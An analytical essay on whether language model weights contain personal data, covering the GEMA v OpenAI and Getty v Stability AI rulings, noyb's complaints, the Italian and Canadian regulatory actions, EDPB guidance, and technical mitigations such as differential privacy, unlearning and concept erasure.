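GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them in answer to simple questions. On 11 November 2025, the Munich court largely agreed, finding that OpenAI infringed copyright both by having the lyrics in the model and when the chatbot produced them. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court was convinced the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in versions 4 and 4o.

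The court reasoned that the lyrics were in the training data and that the model reproduced them in response to simple prompts. It did not matter whether the model stored them one-to-one. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* (2025), the court compared the model to an MP3 file, which holds a simplified version of a recording and still counts as a copy.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on any infrastructure in Germany. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court accepted that a developer can't easily remove training data from a finished model, but left OpenAI to find a way to prevent further infringements. Bird & Bird suggests output filters, licences, or retraining for future versions. A filter would leave the lyrics in the weights, and the court regarded their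 presence there as an infringement in itself. A licence would solve that problem without changing the model, and moving the model to servers outside Germany might satisfy the order on storage.

OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and the case went to the Munich Higher Regional Court. It could eventually reach the CJEU. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges mentioned a Hungarian case already before the CJEU, C-250/25, that raised similar questions of interpretation.

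A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided a case about Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. The picture agency Getty Images accused the model's developer, Stability AI, of training it on millions of Getty's photographs. By the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom and dropped that part of the claim. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that the main copyright question left was whether Stability AI had imported or dealt in an "infringing copy", meaning the model itself.

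The judge, Joanna Smith, held that it had not. Training on the photographs had altered the weights, but in her words "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works". The weights were the product of patterns and features learned in training.

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. According to Tobitt (2025), Getty argues that something can be an "infringing copy" even if nobody made an actual copy, and the judge thought the point could have far-reaching consequences for AI models and software.

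The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. GEMA showed the court nine texts that the model had produced. Getty's remaining argument did not depend on showing that Stable Diffusion had memorised any particular photograph, so the London case is poor evidence of how a court would treat a photograph that a model can reproduce almost exactly.

### From copyright to personal data

Neither judgment binds a data protection authority, but the Munich court's finding that a model can contain song lyrics weakens one of the Hamburg regulator's main arguments, that weights keep only general patterns of language. The same kind of storage can also hold personal data, such as the woman's forum post about her type 1 diabetes.

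It would be harder to prove that the model contains her diagnosis. A lyric is long and distinctive, so a model is very unlikely to reproduce it almost word for word by chance. "Type 1 diabetes" is only three words, so she would have to compare the model's answers for her name with its answers for other names. The Munich ruling also doesn't settle Hamburg's legal argument that nothing in the weights relates to a particular person, because that question does not arise in copyright law.

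The London ruling applies less well to data protection, because copyright protects the way an author expressed something, while the GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person. A doctor's summary of a patient's letter may contain the patient's personal data without copying any of its sentences. Similarly, a model's weights could link the woman's name to diabetes without containing a copy of the forum post.

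Simmons & Simmons disagrees with the Munich court and finds the London and Hamburg views convincing. The law firm argues that an output depends on both the model and the prompt, and that a language model works with probabilities, whereas an MP3 file always decodes to the same result. Neither point is decisive, because an MP3 file also needs a player, and a model can give the same answer nearly every time. The firm also raises a more serious practical concern, which is that if models store personal data, every company that builds a product on someone else's model may have to investigate how the developer trained it.

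GEMA also brought a claim closer to data protection. ChatGPT had sometimes altered lyrics but still attributed them to their real authors, which GEMA said violated the authors' personality rights. The court dismissed the claim because, as MME reports, it did not consider the changes a serious infringement. The GDPR's accuracy principle does not require a serious infringement, so people who complain about false statements have good reason to rely on it instead.

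### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

noyb has used that principle against OpenAI twice. In the first complaint, which it announced in noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), it told Austria's regulator that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. He had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date, and says the company replied that this was impossible. noyb also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed what data lay behind the answer or where they came from, which is what the right of access is for.

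OpenAI offered to block data on certain prompts. noyb considers this insufficient, and its *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that the GDPR applies to data a company keeps to itself as much as to data it shares. This is correct for an ordinary database, where a stored date can be wrong even if nobody looks it up. But the model may not store the wrong date as an entry that OpenAI could replace. Rosenthal's test of GPT-4o suggested that the model had stored only the month and year of Schrems's birth and made up the day.

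The second complaint, noyb's *Complaint* (2025), recounts a much worse mistake. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but Holmen does have three sons and comes from Trondheim, the town in the story. The age gap between the two boys in the story was also similar to the gap between two of his sons. He wrote to OpenAI and got a template reply.

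noyb asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further, until it gave accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary restriction on the use of his data, and suggested a fine. The request for fine-tuning matters most here, because it would require OpenAI to change the weights.

It is unclear what such an order would remove. The conviction was invented, so the training data presumably contained no article about it to memorise. The model may have memorised the true details, or guessed them, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, and a single answer isn't enough to tell which. An order to make the model accurate could also reduce his privacy, because OpenAI would have to train it on more facts about a private person. Training the model to respond that it has no information about him would be less intrusive.

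ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks about a person, and noyb accepts that the chatbot has stopped calling Holmen a murderer. The group still fears that the false information remains in the system, and says Holmen cannot be certain it is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model.

In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen asks whether an invented statement is personal data at all, a question that comes before whether it is accurate. On this view, the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The story about Holmen used his full name and read like a news report, so it should count as personal data, whereas a short story that a user had asked for might not.

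Both complaints are now with the Irish regulator, which supervises OpenAI in Europe, and neither has led to a published decision. The last entry in noyb's log of the Holmen case is from June 2025, and Jansen reported in October 2026 that the Irish regulator was handling the case. The Austrian complaint's move to Ireland appears in a footnote to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

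### Italy's fine

Italy's regulator got further than any other in Europe. It temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, continued to investigate, and announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the regulator found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis". The other findings concerned transparency, age checks, an unreported data breach and OpenAI's failure to run an information campaign. The regulator ordered a new six-month campaign in the Italian media, but the reported sanctions included no change to the model.

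The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the Italian regulator no longer had jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, the regulator of the country where a company has its main European establishment takes the lead in cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act. In February 2024, nine months before Italy issued its decision, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European establishment and became the lead authority.

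According to PPC Land (2026), Italy's regulator argued that this change affected only continuing infringements, not completed ones. The court replied that this would require it to examine the merits to determine who was entitled to examine them. It resolved the case on the first of OpenAI's ten objections, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training or whether the model contained personal data.

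The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the annulled decision the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind. Other European regulators investigating OpenAI had already passed their files to Ireland.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has so far preferred negotiation. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, announced that several technology companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that AI agents can read on a user's behalf. The DPC considers such training a breach of the GDPR, partly because the other people in the conversation are unlikely to know about the agent. Several companies also promised not to train on special-category data. These commitments should keep some private information out of future models, but they do not require anyone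 to remove information from existing ones.

### Canada's recommendation to "untrain" ChatGPT

Canadian regulators have published the most detailed official account of how a frontier developer handles people's rights. In May 2026, the federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta released the results of a three-year investigation into GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. They found that OpenAI had collected too much personal information and had not obtained valid consent.

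OpenAI did not let the investigators examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. Their findings about the models therefore rest largely on the company's explanations and on tests they ran as ordinary users.

OpenAI tells people who ask what its training data contain about them only if it can tie the information to them, for example through an email address or phone number. Otherwise it confirms only whether the name appears. It told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that the data have no index and that a search might expose information about other people with the same name. The woman with diabetes would probably learn only that her name is in the data, unless her post also included her email address.

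When asked for a correction, OpenAI first checks whether the model produces the false statement. It may then try to fine-tune the model. If that fails, it puts the person's name or other details on a blocklist, so that filters catch them in questions and answers. During the investigation, OpenAI added two more methods. It can now prompt ChatGPT to search the web for current information about the person, or block a single detail about a public figure while leaving the rest available. The second method appears to be what Schrems asked for in 2024.

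OpenAI argued, in response to concerns about accuracy, that it uses personal information to produce relevant text by predicting the next word. The regulators looked instead at what people use ChatGPT for, such as writing biographies or assessing job applicants, where a false statement can do serious damage. In one of OpenAI's own tests, its models answered questions about people correctly between 15.5% and 70% of the time without web access. A newer model, GPT-5-Thinking, did much better in a different test based on biographies of notable people, with an error rate of 3.7% without web access and 1.0% with it. That test gives little indication of how accurate the model is about people who are not notable, such as Holmen.

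Canadian privacy law gives people no express right to deletion, but they can withdraw their consent, and a company may keep information only as long as it needs it. OpenAI said that it could not delete information from a trained model. It argued that its models "do not contain or store copies of information that they learned from" and that the influence of each item is spread over billions of weights that later training changes again. The claim that the models contain no copies is hard to reconcile with the extraction studies and the Munich judgment. The spread of influence across the weights does make deletion difficult, but a company's inability to find information in the weights does not show that the information is absent.

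The regulators recommended that OpenAI "untrain" its models so that they no longer use or disclose information about people in Canada that the company had collected without consent. If OpenAI believed this was impossible, it would have to show why. Either way, it was not to use the information to train new models.

This is the closest any privacy regulator has come to demanding that a frontier developer remove personal information from its models, but it was only a recommendation. The federal commissioner cannot issue orders. The provincial regulators can, but they joined the recommendations instead.

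OpenAI disagreed with the findings and did not commit to untraining anything. It said it had retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had not built its current models on them, and now used a tool that masks names and other identifying details in training data. The federal commissioner accepted this and declared the complaint conditionally resolved. The commissioner also concluded that people now have an adequate way to request the removal of their information from outputs and training datasets. That conclusion does not mention the models' weights, and a company can retire a model but keep a copy of its weights.

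The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta were stricter. They found that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain" the consent their laws require for scraped data, and they consider the matter unresolved, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*. Quebec's regulator also considers the question of consent unresolved and has reserved the right to issue orders about its own recommendations. OpenAI's models remain available in British Columbia and Alberta, even though both provinces' regulators consider the models to be based on data OpenAI cannot lawfully use.

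### When the training was unlawful

If a developer trained a model unlawfully, for example on the patient forum without a legal ground, it isn't obvious that using the finished model is unlawful too. The EDPB considered this question in Opinion 28/2024 and distinguished three scenarios.

- The model still contains personal data, such as the woman's diagnosis, and the same developer runs it. Regulators decide case by case whether training and use had separate purposes, and how far the missing legal ground affects the later use.
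- The model still contains personal data and another company, say a hospital, runs it. The hospital should have checked whether the developer trained the model lawfully. This includes looking at the sources of the data and at whether a court or regulator has found an infringement. The riskier the hospital's use of the model, the more thorough the check must be.
- The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. If it can show that running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR no longer applies to that use, and the unlawful training does not affect it. If the hospital then enters patients' details, the GDPR covers those in the usual way.

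The third scenario gives developers a reason to remove memorised details but lets them keep most of what they gained. A model that learned from the forum how people with diabetes write could still recognise them after the developer had removed every name and diagnosis. The developer might still face a fine for the training. In practice, a frontier developer would struggle to prove that a model is anonymous, so the first two scenarios are likely to matter more.

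Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a regulator can fine a company, stop its processing or order it to erase data. The EDPB says in the body of the opinion that a regulator could order a developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset. If that isn't possible, the regulator could order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided that the measure is proportionate.

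Proportionality would be the main obstacle to ordering the erasure of a frontier model. The order would destroy a product that was expensive to train and that millions of people use, possibly because of a few memorised details. A regulator would first have to explain why a filter, a fine or a deadline for the next version would not be enough. Italy's 2023 ban was milder, because it stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data for a few weeks and did not affect the model's weights.

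### Orders to delete whole models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has been ordering companies to delete models and algorithms since 2019.

| Company and year | What it had done | What it had to delete besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Obtained Facebook users' data by deception | Algorithms and equations derived from the data |
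| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users of a photo app about face recognition and about deleting their photos | Face recognition models trained on users' photos |
| WW International, 2022 | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app without parental consent | Algorithms derived from the data |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Used face recognition on shoppers without reasonable safeguards | Models and algorithms developed from the images |

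The EDPB's scenarios depend on whether the model still contains personal data, whereas the FTC asks whether the company built the model from data it should not have had. The FTC aims to stop the company from profiting from that data. Everalbum had to delete its models whether or not anyone could have recovered a face from them. Under the FTC's approach, a developer that trained on the patient forum unlawfully could not save its model by making it anonymous.

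The Everalbum order also required the company to delete "face embeddings" (lists of numbers that software had computed from users' faces) unless the users had expressly consented to them. This is the clearest example of an authority ordering a company to delete a numerical representation of individual people. But each list represented one face and was stored in its own record, so Everalbum could delete it without damaging anything else.

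South Korea's privacy regulator took a similar step in January 2025, when it ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored users of the Korean service Kakao Pay, because Kakao Pay had passed on their data without consent.

Each of these models did one narrow job, and its owner could replace it at modest cost. The FTC has not issued such an order against a frontier developer, and its powers are harder to apply to scraped text. Everalbum had broken promises to its own users, but a developer that copies a public forum has usually promised the forum's members nothing, so the FTC would have to show that the copying itself was unfair. The political climate has also changed. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC orders that unduly burden AI innovation, so that they could be changed or cancelled.

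## What compliance would require of training and of finished models

A developer that wants to keep a woman's diabetes diagnosis out of a language model can remove the forum post that mentions it from the training text, limit how much any one passage affects the weights, alter the finished model, or block the diagnosis in the model's answers. To stop the model from guessing that a user has diabetes from her question about insulin pumps, the developer would have to change the model's activations while it runs.

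### Filtering and pseudonymising the training text

Before training, software can search the text for anything formatted like a phone number, email address or social security number and delete it. This takes little computation but misses a lot. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found many birthdays, email addresses and home addresses in C4, a widely used public web dataset that its makers had already filtered.

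Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, was also asked about 28 public figures and told not to search the internet. It gave a precise birthday every time, a consistent email address 58% of the time and a consistent home address 54% of the time. The birthdays are good evidence of memorisation, but the addresses are weaker evidence because a model can also repeat the same wrong guess.

A diagnosis has no standard format that software can detect, so a developer may do better to break its link with the person. If software replaces the person's name with a placeholder, the model can still learn how people write about diabetes. The EDPB also suggests replacing real names and email addresses with fake ones, and considers this particularly suitable for language models, where the content of the personal data often doesn't matter. Regulators should ask developers who decide against such measures to explain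 their decision.

Software can replace only the names it recognises in training data, and a post that mentions "my sister in Graz" may identify someone without naming her. A fake name may also belong to a real person, and the model could then learn something false about that person, such as a diagnosis. Using a different fake name in each document would make this less likely. The main drawback of removing names is lost knowledge. A model trained without any names could not identify the author of *Beloved*. A developer could keep the names of public figures, but would then have to decide who counts as one.

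These measures mainly serve data minimisation and the necessity step of the legitimate-interest test. The EDPB also recommends a waiting period between collection and training, so that people can object while deletion is still easy.

### Removing duplicates

Repetition makes memorisation more likely, so developers use software that finds identical or nearly identical passages and keeps only one copy of each. This would help the woman if other sites had copied her post. The EDPB lists this among the measures that can help a developer pass the balancing test.

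Deduplication takes little computing power, and many developers already do it to improve their models. But it can't remove a fact that many authors have put in their own words, such as an actor's birthday. Developers also repeat some text on purpose so that the model learns more from their best sources. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's technical report on the model of that name, says that a document could enter the training data up to seven times, although for most sources it was below three. A strict rule against duplicates would stop developers from favouring good text in this way.

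### Training with differential privacy

Deduplication makes memorisation less likely, but differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much the model can reveal about any one training example. The usual method is called DP-SGD. In ordinary training, the software calculates a gradient for each passage, which is a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the change that would make the passage more probable. It averages the gradients of a batch of passages and shifts the weights accordingly. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, set out how DP-SGD changes this:

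1. The software picks a random batch of about B passages.
2. It clips each passage's gradient, which means scaling it down if its length exceeds a fixed limit.
3. It averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the result.
4. It updates the weights with this noisy average and starts again with a new batch.

In symbols, the update is based on

g̃ = (clip(g₁) + clip(g₂) + … + clip(g_B)) ÷ B + noise

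Suppose a model has only two weights and the limit on gradient length is 1. A gradient of (3, 4) has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the software clips it to (0.6, 0.8) by dividing it by 5. A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays as it is. Clipping tends to affect unusual passages most, because the model predicts them badly and they produce large gradients.

A program called a privacy accountant tracks the privacy budget by calculating how much all the steps together could reveal. It expresses the total as ε, where a smaller number means stronger protection. Developers usually choose ε first, then use the program to calculate how much noise they need.

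VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that Google released in September 2025, was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Google trained it for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch. In any given direction, the noise added during training was typically about 0.6 times the most that one sequence could contribute. That noise alone would not hide a sequence very well, but choosing batches at random adds protection. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 12.7 billion sequences, so a particular sequence had only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch.

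The final guarantee was ε ≤ 2, which means that someone who starts out 50% certain that a particular sequence was in the training data can become at most about 88% certain by studying the model. Google also ran the standard prefix test on about a million training passages and found no memorisation, even when it allowed small differences. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some text.

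The model is less capable as a result. The table compares it with a similar Google model trained without differential privacy and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The last two rows come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), in which Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues had the models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that the real Wikipedia article supported.

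| Test | VaultGemma (1B) | Gemma 3 (1B) | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Easy school science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Supported claims, articles on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Supported claims, articles on science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

VaultGemma was probably trained on the science articles. GPT-2 could not have been, because it was released before they were written, yet the two models scored about the same. Ramesh and colleagues also found that differentially private models often produce false statements where they have failed to learn a fact. This matters legally because the EDPB applies the GDPR's accuracy principle to personal data in a model's output. A developer who reduces memorisation could therefore end up with a model that produces more false statements about people.

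Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and went through the data 15 times. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each pass. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and with ε of 13 or less the model learned none of them. These thresholds don't carry over to large models, since VaultGemma learned many facts with ε = 2. Its batches were huge, and the noise that differential privacy adds matters less when it is spread over more examples.

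Larger batches use more computing power, which leaves less for a larger model. McKenna and colleagues found that, for a given amount of computing power, the best model is usually at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without. Adding computing power sometimes brought almost no improvement unless the developer also had more data or accepted weaker privacy. Their own models had fewer than 800 million parameters, so applying these findings to frontier models requires a large extrapolation. Ha and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that mainstream developers were unlikely to adopt the method.

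### Protecting a sequence or a person

VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, explains that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model has essentially not learned it, but if many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally provide it. The guarantee therefore protects a woman whose diagnosis appears in one forum post much better than it would if twenty other sites had copied the post.

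The privacy guarantee even treats copies that Google made itself as separate sequences. If a document entered the data seven times, the limit for the whole document is 7 × 2 = 14. An observer's estimate of the odds that the document was in the training data could then rise by a factor of up to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. The model may reveal far less than this worst case, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

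*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) points out that one user may contribute thousands of examples, and defines a stronger guarantee that covers everything a user has supplied. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) observes that without this guarantee, people who contribute more text get weaker protection. To provide it, a company has to know which texts belong to the same user. It can do this with its own records, and *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (2022) reports that Google had launched a language model trained on user data with such a guarantee. A chatbot provider could use the same approach for the swimmer's chats, but nobody can reliably sort pages scraped from the web by author.

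The GDPR protects the person whom information concerns, whoever wrote it down, so a differential privacy guarantee for each author would not be enough, even with a perfect list of authors. For example, a woman's guarantee would cover what she wrote about her diagnosis, but her sister may have posted about it too. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) concludes that differential privacy can protect someone only as far as leaving one user's data out of the dataset would. The technique suits a medical table with one row per patient much better than ordinary language, in which people constantly write about each other.

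Differential privacy is still the strongest evidence a developer could offer that a model is anonymous, and the EDPB tells regulators to check for it. Unlike an output filter, it protects people even against someone who holds the weights, as *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes. But a model trained this way could fail the EDPB's test because of facts about public figures that appear on thousands of pages.

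### Unlearning

If the woman asks for erasure after training, the developer can be sure of removing her data only by retraining the model without it. It could delete the post now and leave it out of the next version, but it can't retrain a frontier model for every request. Unlearning is meant to be a cheaper substitute. The developer usually trains the finished model a little further to make the unwanted text less probable, while also training it on other text to preserve its abilities.

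Ha and colleagues reviewed tests of unlearning and found that the removed content often comes back when someone

- rewords the question or asks it indirectly
- trains the model further on a small amount of related text
- alters individual neurons
- rounds the weights to save memory, which engineers call quantisation.

Rounding can undo unlearning because unlearning may change each weight only slightly. If it moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and the software then rounds to one decimal place, the result is 0.5, the same as it would have been without unlearning. Ha and colleagues attribute these failures to methods that suppress the visible signs of the data but leave its influence in the weights. In the GPT-J experiment by Nolte and colleagues, a reworded prompt brought back the old answer, which fits this explanation.

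Unlearning can also damage other knowledge, because a model stores unrelated facts in overlapping sets of weights. Some researchers try to limit the damage by first locating the parts of the model that hold the fact they want to remove. The search takes a lot of computation, and they have to repeat it whenever the developer updates the model.

Ha and colleagues propose a method, Whiteout, that replaces the true detail with a plausible false one, such as a wrong birthday or an address that does not exist. The model itself writes about ten sentences that state the false detail, and the developer trains the model on them. The researchers tested this on seven models, using real details the models had already memorised and, in four of the models, details the researchers had planted. Before the treatment, the models gave the true answer in at least 88% of attempts on average. Afterwards they never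 gave it, even when the researchers asked indirectly or demanded ten alternative answers. Neither further training nor rounding the models' weights brought the true answers back.

On three of the models, Whiteout handled 500 requests at once, and scores on three reasoning tests fell by at most three percentage points. This is much better than unlearning usually achieves. But the largest model of known size had 20 billion parameters, and the study covered only birthdays, email addresses and home addresses. It also left out attackers who work from a related person, for example by asking for a neighbour's address.

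Whiteout fits the GDPR badly in one respect, because it would deliberately produce the kind of wrong birthday that Max Schrems complained about. Someone who asked for a false birthday could hardly object to it, but the model would still be giving other users inaccurate personal data. A false diagnosis might be worse than the true one. The developer could instead train the model to refuse to answer, but Ha and colleagues warn that this leaves the link in the weights, where attackers can recover it. Whiteout would also let someone plant false information about another person, so the developer would have to check every request.

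### Removing a trait from the activations

Unlearning would not help the swimmer, because the model infers her diabetes from her message. Concept erasure comes closest to a technical ban on representing a trait. It alters a model's activations so that a probe can no longer detect the trait in them.

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a widely used method called least-squares concept erasure. It aims to prevent any linear probe, which relies on a weighted sum of the activations, from predicting the trait better than a guess made without the activations. For a yes-or-no trait, this requires the average activations to be the same for people with the trait as for people without it. LEACE achieves this while changing the activations as little as possible on average.

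Here is an invented example with four users and only two activations. Two users ask about insulin pumps and two ask for a recipe.

| User | Question | Diabetes | Activations before | Activations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Pump | Yes | (2, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Ben | Recipe | Yes | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| Cara | Pump | No | (−2, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Dev | Recipe | No | (0, −2) | (1, −1) |

Before erasure, a probe can simply add the two numbers. The total is 2 for Ana and Ben and −2 for Cara and Dev, so the probe is always right. LEACE removes the trait as follows:

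1. Calculate the average for each group. It is (1, 1) with diabetes and (−1, −1) without, so the groups differ along the direction (1, 1).
2. Measure how far each user lies along that direction by averaging the user's two numbers. For Ana this gives (2 + 0) ÷ 2 = 1.
3. Subtract that multiple of (1, 1). Ana's activations become (2, 0) − (1, 1) = (1, −1).

After erasure, the two numbers add up to 0 for everyone, and both groups have an average of (0, 0). The full formula, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives it in slightly different notation, is

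h′ = h − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (h − μ)

Here h is a user's list of activations and μ is the average over all users. Σ describes how the activations vary together, and multiplying by Σ^−½ rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. P picks out the part along the trait's direction, and Σ^½ reverses the rescaling. In the example, the activations already vary equally in every direction and μ is zero, so only the subtraction remains. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that, for standardised data, removing a single direction in this way is a special case of LEACE.

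In the example, anyone who knows what each user asked can still recover the trait. Among the pump questions, the first number is now 1 for Ana, who has diabetes, and −1 for Cara, who doesn't. Among the recipe requests, the signs are reversed. The two patterns cancel out in the overall average, which is all that LEACE corrects. A provider knows the topics because it has the users' messages, and a real model's other activations also encode them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* addresses this by removing the trait separately within each group of tasks. That is practical for a system with a few fixed tasks, but not for a chatbot, whose users can ask about anything.

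Groups with equal averages can also differ in spread. If Cara and Dev had both started at (−1, −1), LEACE would have moved them both to (0, 0) and left Ana and Ben at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The group averages would again be equal, but anyone could identify the users with diabetes by checking whose numbers differ from zero. A language model can use such patterns because its layers do more than add and multiply. Some other erasure methods aim to remove every statistical connection with the trait. This stricter condition can require larger changes to the activations.

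Erasure also removes information the developer wanted to keep. Before erasure, the position of the zero showed that Ana was asking about a pump and Dev about a recipe. Afterwards, their activations are identical. The two-number example exaggerates this problem, since LEACE removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no trait and a real model has thousands. But anything that correlates with diabetes, such as an interest in blood sugar or diet, may lie partly along the removed direction. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) compares LEACE with a later method, SPLINCE, which preserves the information relevant to a chosen task. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot would struggle to list every task worth preserving.

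A developer also needs examples of people with and without the trait to find the direction that represents it in the model. For diabetes, this means collecting health data or inventing users, and probes trained on artificial conversations have worked poorly on real ones. One variant of LEACE makes a more precise change but requires a label for whether each person has the trait, so a company using it would have to record who has diabetes to stop its model from representing the condition.

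Finally, the words "insulin pump" remain in the swimmer's message, so if the developer erases the trait in one layer, a later layer may derive it again. The developer would therefore have to repeat the erasure throughout the model. Erasure can still limit how a model uses a trait, as it often did in the film recommendation tests by Yan and colleagues. That could help a company show that it does not tailor answers to a sensitive trait, but it would not prove that the trait is absent from the activations.

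### The dispute over output filters

The last measure is a filter, which leaves the model unchanged. It checks the question, the answer or both, and blocks the reply if the checked text contains something on a list or if a classifier flags that text as sensitive. Filters are cheap, and a company can add a new entry within minutes of a complaint.

Regulators accept output controls as mitigation. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB acknowledges that these controls may not make it harder to extract data directly from the model, but says they can make users less likely to obtain the data by querying it. The EDPB's draft on web scraping and the Council's proposed amendment also rely on output controls for sensitive data.

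The law firm Squire Patton Boggs argues on its blog Privacy World that such measures should not count in the balancing test. They are supposed to count in a developer's favor because they reduce the interference with people's rights, but a filter leaves the data in the weights and only keeps it out of the outputs. In the firm's view, regulators would then be weighing the developer's effort instead of the effect on the people concerned. The firm also rejects the EDPB's comparison with search engines, because a search engine can verifiably remove a result for one person and a developer cannot do the same with a model.

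The objection is right that a filter leaves the data stored in the weights, so it can't settle an erasure request that covers them. But the firm goes too far in saying that filters do not reduce the interference. The woman with diabetes is worse off if her neighbours can get her diagnosis from a chatbot than if it stays in the weights unseen. The balancing test considers the likelihood of such consequences, which a working filter reduces.

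How much a filter should count towards compliance depends on how easily users can get around it. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, users have to trick the filter, for instance by asking for the answer in code. Ha and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly broken such defences, so a regulator should want to see tests against current attacks. If the company publishes the weights, the filter should count for almost nothing, because users can leave it out.

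### Which rules a developer could follow today

Developers can already comply with rules on training data, provided the rules require reasonable precautions and not perfect results. A regulator can check which sites a developer excluded, run the developer's filters on sample text and count the remaining duplicates. Developers can also comply with rules on outputs, with some failures, for models that stay on their own servers.

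Developers cannot today meet a general rule that the weights of a frontier model contain no personal data. Differential privacy comes closest to a guarantee, but training with it from the start has been shown to work only for models far below the frontier, and it doesn't protect facts that appear in many places in the training data. A narrower duty to remove a particular birthday or address looks more realistic after the Whiteout results, if they hold for larger models and the law can accept a false value in place of the true one.

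A ban on representing a trait such as diabetes is the hardest rule to follow. The developer can erase one known pattern that encodes the trait, but it can't show that no other pattern carries the same information. The attempt may also make the model worse at answering questions about diabetes.

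## Effects on inspecting and monitoring models

Rules about what models contain make inspection necessary, because a developer cannot show that a model does not contain a woman's diabetes diagnosis without looking for it. But inspection can itself involve personal data. A test that extracts the diagnosis produces a readable copy of it, and a monitor that checks a user's chats for signs of danger turns a temporary pattern in the activations into a score that the provider can store.

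### What regulators can ask to see

When a developer claims that its model is anonymous, the regulator has to assess the evidence. Paragraphs 44 to 58 of the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 list what that evidence may include.

| Subject | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Training sources | Selection criteria, web addresses, sites the developer excluded |
| Preparation of the data | Filters, pseudonymisation, reasons for not using them |
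| Training method | Steps against memorisation, such as differential privacy |
| Outputs | Measures that make personal data less likely in answers |
| Engineering | Internal or external audits, code reviews, theoretical analysis |
| Attack tests | Who ran them, when, how and with what results |
| Other documents | Impact assessments, advice from the data protection officer, information given to companies that use the model |

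A developer may offer evidence that is not on the list, and no single item decides the matter. Some items also reveal little about individual people. For example, the documents may include the ratio of training data to parameters. A high ratio suggests that the model has not memorised the average passage, but it could still have memorised the woman's post.

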